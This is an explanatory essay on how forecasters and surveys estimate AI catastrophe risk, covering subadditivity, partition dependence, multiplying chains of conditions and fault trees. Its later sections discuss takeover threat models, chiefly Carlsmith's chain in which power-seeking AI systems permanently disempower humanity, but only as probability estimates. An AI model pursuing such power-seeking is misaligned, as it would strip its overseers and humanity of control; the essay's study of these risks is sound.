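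LEAP's own results show roughly how much the threshold matters. The same panel gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The institute also reports a one-in-four chance by 2031, apparently conditional on such an event happening at some point. The overall chance by 2031 would then be about 15% (0.25 × 62%). If the one-in-four figure is unconditional, the chance is 25%. The lower threshold therefore raised the forecast from 0.3% by a factor of roughly 50 to 80.

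LEAP's smaller event has a threshold of fifty deaths, far below the Delphi study's million, which makes it easier to reach. But LEAP asked about an event, while many Delphi experts counted losses that build up slowly, and the Delphi scale also covers political and social harms. It isn't possible to tell from the published data which difference matters more. Still, Saeri and colleagues say that their figures are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, and cite a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That fits the idea that the threshold explains most of the difference between the LEAP and Delphi estimates.

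The gap widens further because the Delphi figures are means and the LEAP figures are medians. A few very high answers can raise a mean a long way without moving the median. In Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, about three times the median of 5%. The effect could be similar here, since the Delphi experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give catastrophe. This cause is the easiest to measure, because anyone can calculate the Delphi medians from the public data.

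A threefold effect from averaging and a fiftyfold effect from the threshold would together make a factor of 150, within the range of 72 to 333. These numbers are rough, but with effects of this size, the Delphi experts need not be much more pessimistic than the LEAP experts about the same events.

The Delphi experts may be somewhat more pessimistic than LEAP's. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, some had nominated themselves, and they rated the dangers they specialized in. The choice of panel can make a large difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and another gave 0.12%. But the organizers chose those 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap is closer to a maximum than to a typical difference. Disagreement may also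 be smaller for less extreme events. LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability than its experts did. Nobody can measure the effect of the panel directly, because the Delphi and LEAP experts never answered the same question.

The business-as-usual assumption makes less difference. Even with mitigation, the 12% for dangerous capabilities is 40 times LEAP's 0.3%.

Asking about each category separately tends to produce higher figures than people would give if they had the whole in mind. This effect is the hardest to estimate, and the public data can't be used to estimate it because Saeri and colleagues never asked for an overall figure. One more question would have been enough, asking for the chance of a catastrophe in any of the 24 categories, on the same scale and by the same date.

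## Why judged parts add up to more than the judged whole

Since the 1970s, psychologists have often made the comparison that the Delphi study left out, but on subjects unrelated to AI. They ask people for the probability of a whole event and, separately, for the probabilities of its parts. The parts usually add up to more than the whole, which psychologists call subadditivity. People also tend not to notice when a list of causes is incomplete, and they give the missing causes' share of the probability to the listed ones.

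### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied incomplete lists using the event "a car fails to start". They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. The full tree had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers told these groups that the categories shown probably didn't cover everything.

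Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved its share into "all other problems". The table gives the average answers reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same psychologists.

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
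| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems", going by the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The group with the first pruned tree answered almost as if the missing branches didn't exist. If they had forgotten those branches completely and scaled the other four shares up to 100%, the battery would have risen to 43.2%, exactly the figure they gave, and "all other problems" to 12.8%, close to their 14.0%. The group with the second tree did slightly better, giving "all other problems" 22.7% where scaling alone would have given 16.7%, perhaps because a dead battery is harder to forget.

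In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. If this carries over to AI, a person who can think of only two or three routes to a catastrophe will probably add too little for the others, and their overall estimate will be too low.

Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch into two. The two halves together received more weight than the single branch had, although they covered the same possible causes.

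Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, made the same kind of mistake. The 16 who saw the first pruned tree put 21.5% on "all other problems", but should have put 44.1%, going by the 13 who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh because scaling alone would have given 9.7%. The mechanics made about a third of the further adjustment they needed, while the students with the same tree made almost none. With so few mechanics, some of that difference could be luck, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

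### Support theory

The leading explanation comes from Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When someone compares description A with an alternative B, the judged probability of A is:

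P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose "an electrical fault" has a support of 2 and "some other fault" has a support of 6. The judged probability of an electrical fault is then 2/8, or 25%. Describing the same event as "a dead battery, a broken starter or some other electrical fault" might raise its support to 3 and its judged probability to 3/9, or 33%. Adding detail to "some other fault" would lower the judged probability of an electrical fault.

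According to *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), detail can raise support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or by drawing their attention to possibilities they already had in mind.

The formula also explains why separate answers add up to more than 100%. Suppose exactly one of three suspects committed a crime, and each has a support of 1. Someone judging the first suspect compares that suspect with "somebody else". This vague description ought to have a support of 2, but it might get only 1.5 because it doesn't bring either of the other two clearly to mind. The judged probability is then 1/2.5, or 40%. The same goes for each suspect, so the three answers total 120%. With only two suspects the total would be 100%, because both questions compare the same two descriptions.

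In an experiment by Tversky and Koehler, people judged death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from natural causes. They almost certainly knew already that heart disease is a natural cause, so the list probably raised their estimates by making the familiar causes more vivid.

### Doctors and search planners

People who estimate probabilities for a living show the same effect. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each of them for the chance of one of four outcomes. The average answers were:

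- 14% for dying in the hospital
- 26% for leaving the hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living more than one year but less than ten
- 69% for surviving more than ten years

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should total 100%. The estimates totaled 164%, with a 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194%. Each estimate was also higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature, so the estimates were too high in this case. The Delphi study's categories overlap, so its sum alone doesn't show that its estimates were too high.

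Support theory predicts that judged probabilities will total 100% when there are only two possibilities. A study of 149 medical students in Toronto fits this prediction. The students all considered the same patient, but half judged the chance of surviving the hospital stay and half the chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%, so people don't simply overestimate whatever a question asks about.

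Respondents might also take a question as a hint that the outcome it asks about is likely. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect, because the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. The effect also appears when people know that the question was chosen at random. In one such experiment, people took the last digit of their phone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

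Judged parts can add up to more than the judged whole even when all the probabilities must total 100%. At Stanford, 59 junior doctors considered a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and the other half had three more diagnoses on their list. All knew that their figures had to add up to 100%. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list, while the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

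Listing more possibilities can also change decisions. In another case, 20% of medical students recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) tested people who plan searches for lost hikers and hunters. Planners divide a search area into segments and assign a probability to each one and to "the rest of the world". According to Hill, long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person has left the search area and the planners haven't extended the search soon enough. Planners spend much of their time on segments inside the area, so support theory predicts that they will give too little probability to the rest of the world.

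Hill gave 32 experienced planners a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. They first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside and outside the search area. Half then gave probabilities for five segments of the area, and the other half for five ways he could have left it. Finally, everyone gave the two overall estimates again. The average estimate of the chance that he was outside rose from 19% to 22% among planners who had considered the ways out, and fell from 16% to 14% among those who had considered the segments.

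This effect is small, and only 11 of the 32 planners showed it. The planners may have wanted to stay consistent with the overall figure they had already given. Their probabilities for the parts were less consistent, and for most planners added up to more than that figure. Highly experienced planners were no less likely to change their overall estimates. Asking AI experts for an overall probability first might therefore protect that figure, but their later figures for individual risks could still add up to too much.

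### The pull toward an equal split

Support theory concerns how a question describes each possibility, but the number of possibilities listed also matters. Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people's probabilities lean toward an equal split over whatever categories they see. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence and suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

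A simple way to write this is as a weighted average of the equal split and the person's own belief. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model of this general form. For a list of n categories and a weight w on the equal split:

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

A person might believe that an event has a 2% chance but give the equal split a weight, w, of 30%. On a yes-or-no question the equal split is 50%, so the person would answer 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 2%, or 16.4%. On a five-level scale, such as the one in the Delphi study, the equal split is 20% and the answer would be 7.4%. The 30% is only for illustration, but any positive weight raises the estimate of a rare event, and raises it more when there are fewer options.

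The pull does the most damage when a survey asks about many risks separately, because nothing limits the total and each question adds its own upward pull. Suppose someone believes in five kinds of catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, and thinks that no two can happen together. The correct total is 10%. With a 30% weight, the format of the survey would produce these totals:

| Format | Judged total |
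|---|---|
| One question about any catastrophe, with five levels of harm | 13% |
| One yes-or-no question about any catastrophe | 22% |
| One list with the five kinds and "no catastrophe" | 32% |
| Five separate questions, each with five levels of harm | 37% |
| Five separate yes-or-no questions | 82% |

The single list puts the total chance of catastrophe at 32%, not 10%, because five of its six entries are catastrophes. An equal split over the list would put it at 83%. A survey that lists many kinds of disaster and only one entry for everything else can therefore still inflate the estimate, even if it makes people's answers add up to 100%.

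These experiments were about other subjects, so applying their results to AI surveys is an inference. If the Delphi experts gave a 30% weight to an equal split, each category's score would be 70% of what they believed plus 6 percentage points. A score of 10% would then reflect a belief of 5.7%, and the 18 highest scores, which add up to at least 191.5%, would reflect beliefs that add up to at least 119%. All 24 categories would score at least 6%, however safe the experts thought some of them were. In the actual study, every category stayed above 5% even with mitigation, which fits this explanation but could equally reflect real concern.

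The pull toward an equal split cannot explain the study's highest figures, though. Dangerous capabilities scored 21.5%, above the equal split of 20%. If this pull affected all experts equally, it would have lowered that figure slightly, from an underlying estimate of about 22%. Partition dependence might help explain why so many categories reached 10%, but it doesn't explain the gap between the figure for dangerous capabilities and the LEAP panel's overall forecast.

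The LEAP panel's answers are also evidence that the weight can be close to zero. A 30% weight would make every answer to a yes-or-no question at least 15%, but the median expert gave 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030, so the weight can't have been more than 0.6% for at least half of the experts. The layout of the question may matter, because LEAP asked for one number, whereas the Delphi experts spread points over five levels, which may have encouraged them to put a few on each.

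In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the narrower question, which named human inability to control AI, got a higher median than the general one. Support theory could explain this as an effect of how the questions described the outcome. Naming a cause may have brought a more specific scenario to mind.

### Exceptions and rival explanations

More detail can sometimes lower an estimate. Sloman and colleagues found that people give an event a lower probability when its description lists untypical examples. In an earlier experiment, students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than a description of the same event that singled out unlikely causes. Weak examples may distract people from stronger ones they would otherwise have thought of. A survey question that illustrated AI catastrophe with a few far-fetched scenarios could therefore get lower answers than one with no examples.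 This exception applies to describing a whole event in more detail, and doesn't show that separate estimates of the parts would add up correctly.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability and that random errors cause the bias. In their model, a person estimates an event's probability by counting how many remembered episodes contain it, and misreads each episode with a small probability d. Suppose two of 100 episodes contain the event and d is 15%. On average, the person correctly counts 1.7 of the two and wrongly counts 14.7 of the other 98, which gives an estimate of 16.4%. Errors push the estimate of a rare event upward because there are many more chances to count it when it is absent than to miss it when it is present.

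The average estimate in this model is P + d − 2dP, where P is the probability the person would give without errors. This equals 2d × ½ + (1 − 2d) × P, the weighted average for a yes-or-no question with a weight of 2d. Random error and a pull toward 50% therefore predict the same answer to a yes-or-no question, which is 16.4% in the example above. For n parts that can't happen together, the sum of the estimates exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d. With five parts and a d of 15%, the excess is 60 percentage points, the same as the gap between 82% and 22% in the table.

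The two explanations give different results when the list is longer. With five levels of harm, random error would still give 16.4%, or about 11% after the person scaled all five answers down to total 100%. A pull toward an equal split would give 7.4%. AI surveys could easily include an experiment that varied the number of levels, which could help to separate the two explanations.

The best evidence for random error comes from combining estimates in a way that should cancel their errors. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. If people misread episodes at the same rate for all four estimates, the average result should still be zero, even though each estimate is biased. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found averages very close to zero, which would be hard to explain if people used unrelated mental shortcuts for the four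 estimates.

But this kind of random error doesn't seem to fully explain the Tel Aviv result. In the model, no average estimate can be lower than d, because people would wrongly count that share of episodes even for an event that never happened. The physicians' average estimate of 14% for dying in the hospital therefore limits d to 14%. The estimates for the four outcomes should add up to 2d more than 100%, which is an excess of at most 28 percentage points. The actual excess was 64 points, and the confidence interval starts at 34. Only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, so the evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, but naming an outcome seems to have had an effect beyond random error.

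The model is also awkward to apply to AI catastrophes because people have no memories of one to count. They would have to be counting imagined scenarios or similar events instead, and it isn't clear that the error rate would be the same.

A large replication supported partition dependence, though not fully. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four studies that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. The original studies changed the wording of a question to suggest a different number of possibilities. For example, "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" suggests two possibilities, while "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday" suggests seven. In the study that used questions like these, 49% of participants gave the equal-split answer (one in seven for the weather) when the wording suggested many possibilities,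 compared with 19% when it suggested two.

In another of the original studies, participants read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chance of success. This study is more like an expert survey because participants had some relevant information. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested more. But only 73 people took part, so the size of the effect was very uncertain.

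Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online and fixed their method and analysis in advance. They found the effect again for the job candidate and for most of the questions where people had little information, but it was weaker than in the original. They found no consistent effect for one of those questions or in a study where people chose between bets. They conclude that partition dependence is real but depends more on context than they had expected. Other research on choices is also mixed. One team failed to find that grouping candies into bowls affects which ones adults pick, while another replicated the original finding.

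### Remedies

Researchers have tested few remedies directly, but several experiments show that some safeguards aren't enough. The mechanics and the search planners made the error despite their experience. The Stanford doctors' answers had to total 100% but still depended on the list. Telling people that the choice of question was random didn't remove the excess.

Tversky and Koehler found somewhat less subadditivity when people judged how often something happens than when they judged its probability. A survey about AI could ask, for instance, in how many of 1,000 possible futures a catastrophe occurs. It is uncertain whether this would reduce subadditivity, because people have to imagine those futures, whereas they know of many actual deaths and car failures.

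An analyst could also try to correct the answers afterward. Clemen and Ulu developed their model to reduce partition dependence. If the weight on the equal split is 30%, the analyst can recover the belief behind a yes-or-no answer of 16.4% by subtracting 15 points (30% of 50%) and dividing by 0.7, which gives 2%. But for rare events, a small error in the weight can more than double the corrected figure or cut it to a fraction. If the weight is really 25%, the same answer reflects a belief of 5.2%.

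Redelmeier and colleagues suggest comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, especially by spelling out the alternatives to the one being judged. They didn't test whether this makes estimates more accurate. An AI survey that followed this advice would describe the ways a catastrophe might not happen as fully as the ways it might. For example, it could list successful safeguards, government intervention and slower progress alongside weapons and loss of control. Listing too many safe outcomes would create the opposite bias, so a careful survey would try more than one list and report how much the answers changed.

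## Multiplying a chain of necessary conditions

Evaluators can also treat a catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen (an AND combination) and multiply the probabilities of the steps. People's tendency to give middling answers inflates the total in a survey of separate dangers, but it lowers the product here, because steps that should get estimates near 100% get lower ones.

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems seize power from humans by 2070 and so destroy humanity's long-term potential. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans to reach their objectives and understand how power would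 help. The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and the median answers from a group of superforecasters in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
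| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

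In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, but fairly small increases would be enough. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, an increase of at most 12 points each, gives 10.4%.

Long chains are always this sensitive to changes in their steps. With six equal steps, the product is 53% if each step is 90%, 26% if each is 80%, and 12% if each is 70%, so taking ten points off every step cuts the result by half or more. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his answer ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates focuses on the uncertainty in such conditional probabilities and reaches a separate estimate of about 1.6%.

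### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to give their own probabilities for the same premises, and twelve allowed it to publish their answers. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. The reviewers weren't a random sample of experts, so the median is weak evidence of expert opinion. Their answers to the separate premises are more useful, because they show which premises people disagree about.

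David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave the lowest overall figure, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave one of the highest, at 65%. They gave similar probabilities for the first premise (75% and 77%) and the same probability for the last (98%). Thorstad gave 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth, while Kokotajlo gave 75% and 95%. The product of Kokotajlo's six answers is about two million times Thorstad's, and the third and fifth premises account for a factor of more than 140,000. To narrow the gap, it would be best to discuss how hard it is to build safe systems before discussing when they will arrive.

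Two reviewers can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. David Wallace, another philosopher, and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at about 2%. Wallace gave such systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but put the chance of very costly failures at 95% if the first three premises held. The engineer put these probabilities at 90% and 10%. If both became certain that the systems would be feasible by 2070, and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%. Two holistic estimates of 2% would not have shown this difference.

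The superforecasters, 21 people recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment, gave median estimates for the first three premises that multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%. Some of the gap on the last three comes from the sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question of ethics, so forecasting skill may not help much.

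The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole chain was 1%. A group's medians for the parts needn't multiply to its median for the whole, even if every member is consistent. Kokotajlo's answers are a clearer case of inconsistency because they come from one person. They multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

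Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thinks that chains like this tend to produce answers that are far too low. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a reply by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, quotes the three parts of the argument:

- People don't adjust later steps enough for the assumption that the earlier ones came true.
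- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, describes Yudkowsky's main example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied only 25% for the remaining two stages. Had he kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used the markets' 75% for the last two combined, his original forecast would have been 4.7%. Poor conditioning on the last two stages can therefore explain an error of about a factor of three. The corrected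 forecast would still have been low, which may have been reasonable at the time.

Conditioning matters most when one underlying cause affects every step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society handles AI badly, in which case each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance. If society handles it well, each has a 50% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 70% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 12%. But the probability that all six happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, which is 27%. The 12% figure is too low because each step that happens is evidence that society is handling AI badly, which makes the next step more likely. Given the first five, the sixth has an 88% chance.

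Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises could be linked in a similar way. Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that few AI systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. If so, most futures that satisfy the fourth premise also satisfy the fifth, and Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth is too low. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was considering a revision. Raising the 40% to 80% would double the overall estimate.

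Other premises seem to have less in common. Carlsmith points out that the difficulty of making AI safe has no obvious connection with when powerful AI arrives. A person's uncertainty about the two can still be linked, because if pessimists turn out to be right about the first three premises, their predictions about the last three deserve more trust. Someone estimating the probabilities has to imagine trusting the pessimists more before they have been proved right, which is much harder than doing so after they have been right three times.

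Soares notes that someone who avoids extreme probabilities and tries to sound reasonably uncertain will answer about 50% at each step, which gives 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the method. But Carlsmith's six answers ranged from 40% to 95%, with a geometric mean of 61%. Six answers of 50% would have given less than a third of his 5%.

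A better test is to ask the same person for a short chain and a long one. Carlsmith's report includes a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is slightly lower than the result of the longer chain, the opposite of what the bias would produce, but the comparison is weak evidence because Carlsmith tried to make the versions agree. Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. After guessing that the longer version would come out lower, Soares filled in all six premises and got 69%. This is one person's quick attempt, but it suggests that knowing about the bias doesn't fully remove it, and that the bias can be modest, since doubling the number of steps reduced the answer by only about a tenth.

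Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound because it misses some routes to catastrophe. The extra point or two implies that these routes make up between a sixth and just over a quarter of the total risk. Soares thinks they add more, especially through systems deployed by accident. Carlsmith replies that some premises are very hard to avoid. For instance, a power-seeking AI can hardly disempower humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage. The product is most likely to miss routes where incentives are weak, or where safe AI is easy to build but people still get it wrong. Carlsmith doubts that these make up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, the 5% would become 10%.

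### The case for chains

Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all. That goes further than the three objections justify, because a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. A wrong product always comes from a wrong number or from treating a step as necessary when it isn't. People who give one overall figure can make the same mistakes, and nobody else can see them. Carlsmith also argues that a very short chain can hide how many things have to go wrong.

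Kaufman's reply concerns another chain, about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Yudkowsky had called that chain an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman answers that the probabilities were conditional, as a footnote said, and that there was only one plausible route from freezing to revival. Kaufman had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would justify signing up, so a wish for a low answer can't explain the result. But Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine several surprising steps, and that the first version was flawed because its many categories for "other" failures together came to 75%.

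Kaufman also points to businesses, which routinely multiply the shares of customers who get through each stage of a sale, and says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. The comparison is only partly encouraging for AI risk, because a business can count how many visitors put something in their basket and how many of those go on to pay. There are no such counts of how often power-seeking AI systems go on to disempower humanity.

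A good chain also needs the right number of steps. Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. This requires several unlikely things, so it would be a mistake to treat it as one event with a moderate probability. For less absurd predictions, Carlsmith recommends finding whatever links the steps and making it a separate premise. In the example about society, this would mean first asking how society handles AI, then estimating the six steps separately for each case. The answer would be 27% instead of 12%, and people could argue openly about the 50%.

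### Chains that end in survival

Soares doesn't regard Carlsmith's chain as the natural way to divide up the problem. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), posted under a username, Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90% because so much has to go right for humanity to survive. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The requirements fall into three groups:

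- The world has to leave room for a plan that works. For example, a leading developer needs enough time to make its system safe before a rival deploys a dangerous one.
- Researchers have to solve the technical problem, which includes noticing every lethal flaw early enough to fix it.
- The organization that builds AGI has to recognize a real solution, act on warning signs and keep its technology from leaking.

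On this view, survival depends on meeting every requirement (an AND combination), so failing any one is enough for catastrophe (an OR combination). The bias against extreme probabilities then makes catastrophe look more likely.

Suppose someone considers a chain of six steps to catastrophe and another chain of six steps to survival, and each step in either chain has an 89% chance. Both chains put the probability of catastrophe at about 50%. If the person is uneasy about answers that high and writes 80% for every step, the first chain gives a 26% chance of catastrophe. The second gives a 26% chance of survival, which means a 74% chance of catastrophe. Although every answer was lowered by the same nine points, the second chain's estimate is now nearly three times the first's.

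Rewording the premises doesn't protect against this. Carlsmith's report includes "positive" versions in which readers estimate the chance that each premise is false, and these give a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But avoiding catastrophe still requires only one premise to fail, so the structure is the same. Soares points out that someone who answered 50% throughout the six-step version would put survival at 63 in 64. Carlsmith had the more limited purpose of countering a habit. Some people think it is a virtue to be skeptical of any claim and so give it a low probability, which with the positive wording raises the estimate of catastrophe instead of lowering it.

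Soares illustrates a real survival chain with three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without meeting all three. If it had even a 30% chance of surviving when at least one requirement fails, its overall chance would rise from 22.5% to about 46%. Soares likewise objects that some steps in Carlsmith's chain may not be necessary.

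Soares accepts much of this. A very good technical solution could make up for a badly run organization, and a society that solved one of the problems would probably be better at solving the rest. The probability of survival is therefore higher than the product, and listing more requirements can't push it below the chance that humanity turns out to be much more competent than Soares expects. Soares's high estimate of ruin depends mostly on a low opinion of humanity's competence, based partly on the response to COVID-19. One commenter pointed out that the argument also relies on an unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Anyone who doubts this would put the probability of survival higher.

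Soares suggests building both chains and reconciling them. This is a good check because the chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. The person who wrote 80% for every step would get 26% for each outcome, leaving 48% unaccounted for. The check can show that something is wrong, but not which steps are wrong.

### A tree with a number at every level

A tree can avoid taking sides between the two chains by dividing all possible futures into branches that don't overlap. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, built a public website that does this. Users choose a danger, such as human extinction, and a period, such as 30 years. They then split the future into worlds where AI makes the danger more likely and worlds where it doesn't, and estimate the danger in each:

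P(danger) = P(AI-driven) × P(danger | AI-driven) + P(not AI-driven) × P(danger | not AI-driven)

The AI-driven branch splits again by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. The single-AI case splits further by whether that AI has any internal model of the danger and, if so, whether it expects its actions to cause the danger.

Adding branches to this tree doesn't push the total toward zero, because the total is a weighted average of the probabilities at the ends of the branches. The website's reset button sets every value to 50%, which makes the total 50% regardless of the number of branches. Multiplying six 50% steps in a chain would give 1.6%. People who prefer moderate answers will therefore get a moderate total from the tree, which is a serious overestimate if the danger is small.

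Users can also "pin" a branch by typing in its probability directly instead of filling in everything underneath. They can still edit the lower numbers, but those no longer affect the total. Clicking a triangle switches between the typed figure and the one calculated from the lower numbers, so users can see whether the two agree.

A user's pinned estimate for a branch might easily disagree with the figure calculated from the estimates below it. Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that the world is AI-driven and, if it is, a 40% chance that the danger comes mainly from one AI and a 60% chance that it comes from several. If the user puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% with one AI and 20% with several, the AI-driven branch has a 24% risk. But the same user might have pinned that branch at 10%. With a 2% risk in the other worlds, the total is 17.4% using the calculated figure and 7.6%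 using the pinned one. Given subadditivity, one would expect a gap in this direction. The website doesn't settle which estimate is right, and pinning only makes the total follow the holistic one. A user who wants consistent beliefs has to change either the pinned estimate or the ones below it.

The website can also compare two people's trees and find the numbers that contribute most to their disagreement. In an example from Herrington and colleagues, persuading one person to raise their estimate of the risk from multiple AIs from 10% to 15% increases that person's total by 2.2 percentage points, because they give the multiple-AI branch a weight of 44%. Agreeing on one number can also move two totals further apart. This happens when the person with the higher total has the lower estimate for one branch and raises it to match the other person's.

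Users can also enter ranges instead of single numbers. The recommended setting then draws a random value from each range, independently of the others, and repeats this many times. This again ignores the links between steps. Someone who is too optimistic about one branch is probably too optimistic about others, so independent draws tend to make the final range too narrow.

Building the tree helped its creators notice a possibility they had mostly ignored, that a powerful and well-meaning AI could cause a catastrophe by mistake. But they wanted a structure that people with any view could accept, and some readers found that it left out what mattered most to them. One commenter's estimate depended mainly on whether governments would agree to a strong ban and how hard it is to make AI safe, and the tree has no branch for either. The commenter would have to factor both into every probability, and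 the website's comparison tool couldn't show whether they disagreed with someone about the ban or about the technical problem.

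## Fault trees, event trees and bow-tie models

The website's tree sorts possible futures into branches. Engineers draw trees that connect a disaster to its causes, so one diagram can show both alternative dangers and chains of necessary steps.

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts with the top event, asks what could directly cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. The analyst stops at basic events, such as a stuck switch, which are simple enough to be given their own probabilities. Symbols called gates connect the levels and show whether the events below are combined with OR or AND.

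Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a training text from the US nuclear regulator, describe two pumps that send water to a reactor through a single valve. The top event is that no water arrives, which happens if the valve fails closed or if both pumps stop. These are the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the top event. With C for the valve failing, A and B for the pumps failing, + for OR and · for AND:

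top event = C + A·B

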